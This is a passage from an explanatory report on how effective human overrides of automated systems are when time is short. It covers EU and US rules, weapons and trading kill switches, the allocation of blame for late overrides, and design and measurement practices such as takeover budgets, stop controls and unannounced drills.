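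Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to intervene. A regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system that allows 2 seconds for a difficult decision, but a company could reply that a longer window would be disproportionate. Until technical standards or court rulings provide figures, each company has to judge for itself how much time is enough.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. If each independently catches 70 percent of false matches, together they catch 91 percent. The gain is smaller if both rely on the same poor image, because they may make the same mistake, as three groups of Patriot operators did when they all mistook the same Navy jet for a missile.

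These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which come under separate EU rules. It also does not cover most coding agents, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses.

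### Weapons and the limited veto

The AI Act excludes military systems. The US Department of Defense has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot or to be able to veto it. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that people can also exercise this judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. What van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control can therefore be enough to meet the requirement.

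The directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt for further instructions. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons are exempt if an operator supervises them and can end an engagement in time to prevent unacceptable damage. The directive does not specify how many seconds the operator must have to intervene.

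Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argued in *Staying in the Loop* (2016) that a limited time to veto an attack is not acceptable control over it. In his view, this leaves no room for doubt or deliberation and reinforces automation bias.

Suppose a weapon identifies 12 targets in a minute and its operator needs 15 seconds to check each one. The operator can check only 4, and must either veto the other 8 attacks or let them go ahead without checking. The weapon is at level 6 for all 12 targets, but the operator has a meaningful veto over only 4 of them.

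Defenders of a short veto can argue that a ship under missile attack may be lost if its weapons wait for approval, and that the operator can decide beforehand when to switch the system on and which area it covers. This argument is strong when the targets are missiles over open sea, but much weaker when the weapon selects among people or vehicles on land, because the operator has more to check and waiting may do less harm.

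### Kill switches in finance

EU law is more specific about trading. A 2017 regulation requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm's monitoring must raise an alert within 5 seconds of a relevant event. Its compliance staff must always be able to use the kill function or reach someone who can, and the firm must be able to identify the algorithm and trader responsible for each order.

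Knight Capital's staff lacked nearly all of this in 2012. But the EU rule sets no limit on how long people may take to decide. At Knight's average rate of loss, a 5-second delay in the alert would have cost less than $1 million, while each minute of discussion cost about $10 million. Kill functionality also does not reverse completed trades, so the firm still has to sell whatever it bought by mistake.

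American law relies more on automatic limits. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistaken. It does not expressly require a kill switch. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed requiring one for algorithmic traders, but it withdrew the plan in 2020 in favour of broader principles for exchanges. A limit protects better against a failure like Knight's, but a kill switch can stop faults that stay within the limits.

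| Rule | Must an override exist? | Is there a stated time? | Must people be able to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 | Yes, with exceptions for emergencies and severe failures | At least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself | Partly, through warnings and checks on attention |
| Regulation 185 | ADSF-1 features need a user who can take over | Probably left to the safety case | The system must check the user's readiness |
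| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, where appropriate and proportionate | No | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not for every weapon | Not in seconds | Trained operators must understand the controls |
| EU trading rule | Yes | Immediate cancellation, and alerts within 5 seconds | Partly, through access at all times |
| SEC market access rule | Not expressly | Limits apply before an order reaches the market | No, because the limits are automatic |

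The times in the table apply to machines and warnings, and none comes with a requirement that a certain share of people succeed in time. American nuclear regulators, however, expect every crew tested in a simulator to finish before the deadline.

### The moral crumple zone

When an override comes too late, the person who gave it is easy to identify, while the people who designed the alert or set the cutoff may have done so years earlier. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense.

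One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the command to close the valve. The operators reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them.

The outcome of the Tempe crash partly fits Elish's description. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and inadequate supervision of operators as contributing factors.

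In the Knight case, by contrast, the SEC penalised the firm and not the technicians who had made the losses worse. Regulators can do this more easily in finance because the firm has the duty to control trading.

### Responsibility and the power to act

One way to test whether blame is fair is to estimate how much the operator could have changed:

*Power to prevent harm = P(harm if the operator does nothing) − P(harm if the operator responds as well as people can)*

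Suppose that a car is certain to crash unless its driver acts, and that attentive drivers avoid 5 percent of crashes when the alert sounds 1 second before impact and 90 percent when it sounds 5 seconds before. The driver's power is then 0.05 with the later alert and 0.90 with the earlier one. The driver has full authority over the car in both cases, but a designer who chooses the later alert removes most of the power that should come with that authority.

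The answer also depends on the moment from which the power is measured. In Tempe, the operator could do almost nothing in the last second, but she would have had time to respond if she had been watching the road. If she was at fault, the fault lay in looking away and not in steering too late. Fair blame for a late override therefore depends on why it was late:

| Why the override was late | Who could most easily have prevented it |
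|---|---|
| A slow network or processor delayed the command | The designer, or the company that maintains the system |
| The window was shorter than people need | The designer, and any regulator who approved it |
| The alert was missing or misleading | The designer |
| The operator was distracted | The operator, and an employer who failed to supervise |
| The operator hesitated over an unclear case | Often nobody at the time |

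Civil courts can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent responsible for a crash in which a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system hit a parked car, killing a woman and injuring her companion. The driver had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

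A European product liability directive covers products, including software, sold from December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer whose defective product injures a bystander cannot reduce its liability by showing that an operator also responded too late. If the injured person is an operator who was careless, a court may reduce the compensation.

### Why operators keep some responsibility

Elish's argument is consistent with holding operators answerable in some cases. Someone whose job is to watch the road can choose not to watch television, and a rule that excused every late response would give operators less reason to stay alert. In the Miami case, treating the driver only as a victim of bad design would also have ignored his own choices.

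Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war, because the people harmed in war may have nobody else to hold to account. This duty is fair to a commander who had days to decide where to use the weapon, but less fair to an operator who had 5 seconds to veto a shot.

American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives that pilot final authority over it. The pilot may also depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The pilots of the 737 MAX had this legal authority but lacked an effective control for exercising it, so the law alone did not give them power over the aircraft.

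British law is meant to hold drivers responsible only for what they can do. The Scottish Law Commission, working with its counterpart for England and Wales, concluded that people whose attention has wandered should not be accountable for missing problems while a car drives itself. The person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge, must still be qualified and fit to drive, because the car may signal them to take over.

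Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a transition demand requires the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set transition period. The user is generally protected from prosecution for how the car drives until that period ends. If the period were 10 seconds and drivers responded like those in the invented car, whose median takeover time was 4 seconds, about 6 percent would become legally responsible for a car they were not yet controlling.

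## Which design choices make an override effective when time is short?

Designers can reduce late responses by giving people more time and helping them use it better. Some overrides will still come too late, so the controller also needs a way to handle them, and its owner needs to measure how often people succeed.

| Design choice | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alert people earlier | Simulator experiments | More false alarms |
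| Slow the process | Physics | Lost output, or danger to others nearby |
| Start with a reversible step | Expert judgement | Extra work |
| Commit as late as is safe | Saved fighter aircraft | A smaller margin for error |
| Settle foreseeable choices in advance | Expert judgement | Rules that do not fit the situation |
| Name the action needed | Pilot experiments and incident records | More harm when the advice is wrong |
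| Show the time left | Mostly expert judgement | People may use up the time |
| Provide one simple physical control | Accident investigations | Accidental stops |
| Report at once whether an override worked | Accident investigations and expert judgement | Extra sensors and messages |
| Run unannounced drills | One simulator test | Disruption, and alarms that people take for drills |

### Gaining time

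An early alert lets people look at the situation before they have to act. In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) analysed 38 drivers who played a tablet game in a simulator while the car drove itself through a town. In one session, the car asked them to take over 5 seconds before it would hit a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. In another, it also asked them to monitor the road, 7 seconds before any takeover request.

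With the early request, drivers braked an average of 1.86 seconds after the takeover request, compared with 2.30 seconds without it. Seven seconds of extra warning made them brake only 0.44 seconds sooner, but a car at 50 km/h travels 6 metres in that time. On average, drivers also had their hands on the wheel before the takeover request, rather than 2.64 seconds after it.

The car asked drivers to monitor every crossing, although three in five crossings had no pedestrians. These unnecessary requests did little harm because drivers only had to look up. They braked needlessly at one of 114 empty crossings, and 31 of the 38 drivers preferred the system with the early request. But each session lasted about 14 minutes, which may be too short for people to start ignoring the requests. Lu and colleagues cite two other studies in which people came to ignore frequent unnecessary warnings.

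*Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (2022) also found that drivers controlled the car better after advisory warnings, and that 87.6 percent of them watched the road from the warning until they took over. That analysis covered only successful takeovers, 452 in total, so it cannot show whether the warnings prevented failures. An alert can also come too early. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment with two-stage warnings in which drivers preferred a 7-second gap between the stages. When the gap was 9 seconds, they paid more attention to their other task.

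A controller can also warn people when it is compensating for a problem. For example, an unmanned boat may add engine power to keep its speed when seaweed fouls its propeller. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend that the boat report this immediately, so that its supervisor knows about the problem before the engine reaches its limit. They work for a defence contractor and give no test results for this proposal.

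Slowing the process gives people more time and can make a late response less harmful. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is 7 seconds, or 194 metres, from a stationary obstacle when it asks the driver to take over. If it also brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, it reaches the obstacle after 8.2 seconds at 70 km/h. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops just short of the obstacle even if the driver does nothing. The drawback is that a car behind may run into it, and the braking would have been unnecessary if the system had mistaken a shadow for an obstacle.

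If the process cannot slow down, the controller may be able to start with a reversible step. An AI agent told to delete old records by midnight can move them to a hidden folder and erase them a month later. The agent clears the records on time, and the manager has a month to object instead of a few hours. This does not work if the law requires the company to destroy the data that night, or if someone acts on the records' absence in the meantime.

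Committing later gives slow people a chance to respond but uses up the safety margin. Waiting another second is worthwhile if:

*share of people who respond in that second × harm they prevent > added risk of missing the deadline × harm of missing it*

The benefit of adding another second to the response window shrinks quickly as the window gets longer. In a hypothetical car with a median takeover time of 4 seconds, extending the window from 10 to 11 seconds lets another 1.7 percent of drivers respond, but extending it from 15 to 16 seconds adds only 0.3 percent. The F-16's ground collision system can wait until almost the last moment because it doesn't have to leave time for a pilot to react.

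Finally, people can make some decisions before time is short. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a surveillance drone that may come across civilians. Its operator could watch the video and order the drone to climb whenever civilians appear, or could decide before the flight that it must never fly low over them. When eight soldiers worked with robots in a virtual-reality mission, several said they wanted meaningful control, but not if it meant approving many of the robots' actions. A rule set in advance may not fit the situation, however. If a civilian is injured, the drone may need to fly low to help, so the operator still needs a way to override the rule.

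### Matching the time budget to the driver

A fixed time budget is too short for some drivers and longer than others need. In November 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed setting the budget separately for each takeover. They based the proposal on their simulator experiment with 57 drivers aged 18 to 72.

The car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. When it was 7 seconds from the site of a crash, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" The driver then had to change lanes, pass the crash and move back. Each driver did this nine times, with traffic of 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre and one of three versions of a memory task. After each takeover, drivers rated their own performance and the risk, and said how many more or fewer seconds of warning they would have liked.

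All the drivers avoided the crash, but they generally wanted more than 7 seconds. Denser traffic made the time feel shorter, while a harder memory task did not, although it made drivers less satisfied and more worried. Liang and colleagues call the time left after the first input the takeover buffer. The best results came with buffers of 5 and 6 seconds, which differed little, so they cap the buffer instead of making it as long as possible. Their rule is:

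*Time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 seconds, if the prediction is 3 seconds or less*

*Time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 seconds, if the prediction is more than 3 seconds*

The two buffers are the median times that faster and slower drivers said they wanted. Liang and colleagues think the faster drivers may have wanted more time because they had responded hastily.

The rule has an odd effect at 3 seconds. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a prediction of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. Liang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the drivers' preferences, which avoids the jump:

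*Preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds*

The two-part rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds, with a 13 percent smaller average error. But most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget would probably have matched better too. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from adapting the budget to the driver.

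The experiment also cannot show that a longer buffer causes better driving. Every driver had 7 seconds, so only those who took over within 1 or 2 seconds had 5 or 6 seconds left. They may have done well because they were skilled or the traffic was light. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the time budget. No driver in the study experienced an adaptive budget. Liang and colleagues also intend the rule for non-urgent situations. If another car suddenly cuts in, the controller has no spare time to allocate.

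### When the prediction is wrong

If the predicted takeover time is too long, the alert comes earlier than necessary and may seem like a false alarm. If it is too short, the driver loses part of the buffer. Suppose the controller predicts 4 seconds and therefore allows 9.3:

| Actual takeover time | Time left to steer or brake |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
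| 8.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 10 seconds | None |

Liang and colleagues suggest a minimum buffer of 1 second, so this driver can be up to 4.3 seconds slower than predicted.

Whether that is enough depends on how accurate the predictions are. In *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) trained a machine-learning model on 519 average takeover times from the 129 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. Its typical error was 0.81 seconds, well within the buffer. The most useful predictors included urgency, the time budget, age and whether the driver was holding a device.

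But these were predictions of group averages, and Ayoub and colleagues point out that collisions depend on how long each individual takes. They also left out the slowest group as an outlier. Individual times can be longer than any of the averages, and ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in a study of non-urgent takeovers cited by Wang and Zhou. Some of those drivers might have taken over faster in an emergency, but a sleeping driver could not have.

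Predictions also need information about the road. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) compared takeovers for pedestrians and for crashes ahead, while drivers did nothing else, held a conversation or did a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeovers more than the distraction did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. A camera that films only the driver would not detect the type of hazard. The car may not detect it either, since it sometimes requests a takeover because it cannot identify what is ahead.

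The time budget also affects how quickly drivers take over. Ayoub and colleagues cite analyses in which each extra second of warning lengthened takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. If the model predicted a takeover time of 4 seconds from tests with a 7-second budget, allowing 9.3 seconds could add about 0.5 to 0.7 seconds.

It is therefore safer to use predictions only to lengthen a time budget that is already adequate for most drivers. The car should also time its own emergency stop by the distance to the obstacle and the strength of its brakes, whatever the model predicts about the driver.

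### Using the time well

An alert saves time if it names the action needed as well as the fault. An older version of the airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS sometimes told pilots to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". This meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording didn't specify which way to adjust. A bulletin by Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reports as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots did not respond correctly. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), some pilots had unintentionally done the opposite, and the new version instead announces "Level off, level off". Clear wording does not guarantee a prompt response, though, as many pilots in a later European radar study were still slow to level off.

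A wrong alert does more harm when it tells the operator what to do. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. One group had no aid, another had a display of the aircraft's status, and a third had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, particularly with the display that gave commands.

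Which display is better therefore depends on how often the system is right. Suppose people with a command display act correctly 90 percent of the time when the system is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. With a status display, the figures are 85 and 55 percent. The command display is then better only if the system is right more than 83 percent of the time. Inagaki and colleagues' "Go" and "Abort" messages for takeoff have the same weakness, because they save time only if the pilot can rely on them.

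A countdown helps people choose between checking an alarm and acting immediately. It should show the time left for each action separately, as with cooling and cancelling in the invented reactor. There is little direct evidence, and a generous countdown can encourage people to wait, as a 60-second one apparently did in the takeover research. Sound may work better for drivers who are looking elsewhere. Van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen, in *Priming Drivers Before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, tried a pulsing sound that increased as the handover approached, so that drivers on their phones could hear that time was running out.

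Once people decide to intervene, they need a control they can find and operate without thinking. A single physical button is faster than a menu. It is also more dependable if it has its own circuit, because a software fault that causes the emergency can also disable a button on the screen. In the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, separate circuits prevented a software error from causing overdoses. A separate circuit costs more and can fail unnoticed, so someone has to test it regularly.

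### Where the principles conflict

Earlier alerts cause more false alarms because the controller has less information when it issues them. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the agency's 2003 design standard, advises against interrupting people when they are busy or at a critical moment. But an approaching deadline may leave no better time to alert them. One compromise is to make the alert stronger as evidence of a problem increases. For example, a crane could first highlight a doubtful move on the screen, then sound an alarm if a second sensor also detected a problem.

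*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* likewise recommends that displays be no more assertive than necessary. Its guidelines draw on 120 articles and comments from groups of eight and thirteen practitioners. The paper calls for experiments to test whether the guidelines work.

Making a stop button easy to press also makes accidental stops more likely. Asking "Are you sure?" prevents some of them but takes time. In the hypothetical car, a 2-second confirmation would cut a 10-second window to 8 seconds and raise the share of drivers who respond too late from 6 to 12 percent.

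If pausing is safe, the controller can stop at the first press and ask for confirmation afterwards, so an accidental press causes a delay of a few seconds and a deliberate stop isn't delayed. If pausing is dangerous, the control can require a movement that is quick but unlikely to happen by accident, such as holding the two buttons on the defibrillator vest.

The FAA's standard advises against letting automation veto a person's action with no way to override the veto, "unless there is not enough time" for the person to decide. Cowen and Williams similarly prefer active human consent to a mere veto, except when the time available is close to zero. Both positions rest on expert judgement, and neither gives a time threshold in seconds. Designers can find that threshold only by measuring how long people take with the actual system.

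### Handling late overrides

People can plan their response only if they know the cutoff. The cutoff should be as close to the point of no return as safety allows, while leaving time for the machine's delays. If the warehouse crane's brake has to close by noon and takes up to 150 milliseconds to close, the crane's cutoff must be at least 150 milliseconds before noon. A button press can take another 185 milliseconds to reach the motion program, so the countdown on the supervisor's screen should end 335 milliseconds before noon. An earlier cutoff needs a separate reason, such as preventing traders from gaming an auction.

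The controller should acknowledge every override at once, even if it cannot carry it out. Otherwise the supervisor may press the button again, or assume that the first press worked and look away. The controller should report that the crane has stopped only when a sensor shows that it has, because a command can be received without taking effect. At Three Mile Island, for example, a valve stayed open after it was commanded to close.

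FAA's standard asks for brief and unambiguous responses to commands. After a late override, the response should also explain the result and offer the best remaining option:

| What happened | Message to the crane's supervisor |
|---|---|
| The override worked | "Stopped. Pallet 14 is still on the hook." |
| The override came after the release | "Too late: pallet 14 released. Press STOP to hold pallet 15." |
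| Stopping would be more dangerous | "Still moving: a stop here could drop the pallet. Stopping in 3 seconds." |
| The hook has no working sensor | "Stop received. Hook position unknown. Keep people away." |

Each message should begin with the result because the supervisor may have time to read only a few words. This recommendation is based on accidents and expert guidance, and designers should test the wording with the people who will use it.

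A log of late overrides can show which part of the system to improve. Suppose the crane's log records 40 late overrides in a year. If 30 missed the cutoff by less than half a second, a faster network or a slightly later cutoff could allow most of them to take effect. If they missed it by varying amounts, up to 20 seconds, the supervisors probably need an earlier alert or clearer information. The log omits cases where supervisors saw the problem but never pressed the button, so managers also have to ask them about those.

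### Measuring whether overrides work

The most useful measure is how often people prevent harm when an override is needed:

*Override effectiveness = correct overrides that take effect in time ÷ occasions when an override is needed*

The second number has to include occasions when nobody responded. Suppose the crane made 50 dangerous moves in a year, the supervisor tried to stop 40 of them, and 36 of those attempts worked. The supervisor stopped 72 percent of the dangerous moves, but counting only the attempts would give 90 percent. The company should also count unnecessary stops, because a supervisor who stopped every move would score 100 percent.

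A good system rarely makes a dangerous move, so the company running it needs drills. People who expect a drill are more alert than usual, so the results overstate how well they would normally respond. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in a final session of their experiment. They told drivers that the car would issue a takeover request if it detected a critical event. At the last crossing, the car signaled drivers to monitor the road but issued no takeover request when pedestrians stepped out.

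Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. A camera that checked only whether drivers were watching the road would have rated all three as ready. All three said afterwards that they had expected the car to prompt them to take over. The other 35 avoided a collision, an effectiveness of 92 percent, but with so few drivers the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 98 percent.

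By the same measure, the Halden crews were about 50 percent effective in the harder burst-tube emergency, although they knew they were being tested. Airports run unannounced drills during real work, using software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. These drills measure whether people notice a danger, which is only the first part of an override.

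A crane company could do something similar by announcing a move that would crush a dummy load. If the supervisor did not stop the crane, it would stop itself just before contact. The FAA's standard recommends testing automation with representative users in realistic conditions, both when the automation works and when it fails. The crane drills should therefore include night shifts, slow networks and faulty sensors. They should also be rare enough that supervisors don't assume a real alarm is another drill.

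Showing that an override is highly effective takes many drills. To be 95 percent confident that people succeed more than 95 percent of the time, the company needs 59 drills in a row without a failure. To be equally confident that they succeed more than 99 percent of the time, it needs 299. These figures assume that the drills are independent and as hard as real emergencies. If one supervisor passed all 59 drills on quiet mornings, the company would still know little about how the night shift would perform.

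The company can then work out how effective overrides have to be:

*Required effectiveness = 1 − tolerable accidents per year ÷ dangerous controller errors per year*

If the crane makes 20 dangerous errors a year and the company will tolerate one accident every two years, supervisors have to stop 97.5 percent of the errors. If they stop only 92 percent, they would let through 1.6 a year, and the company would have to reduce the crane's errors to about 6 a year or add an automatic safeguard.

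Until the company has done so, its safety calculation should assume that supervisors prevent no accidents, as Akintoye and Harrow assumed for alarms that left operators too little time. This is stricter than crediting supervisors with the measured 92 percent, and it ignores the many accidents they would still prevent. But it stops the company from justifying a dangerous crane by arguing that supervisors usually catch its mistakes.
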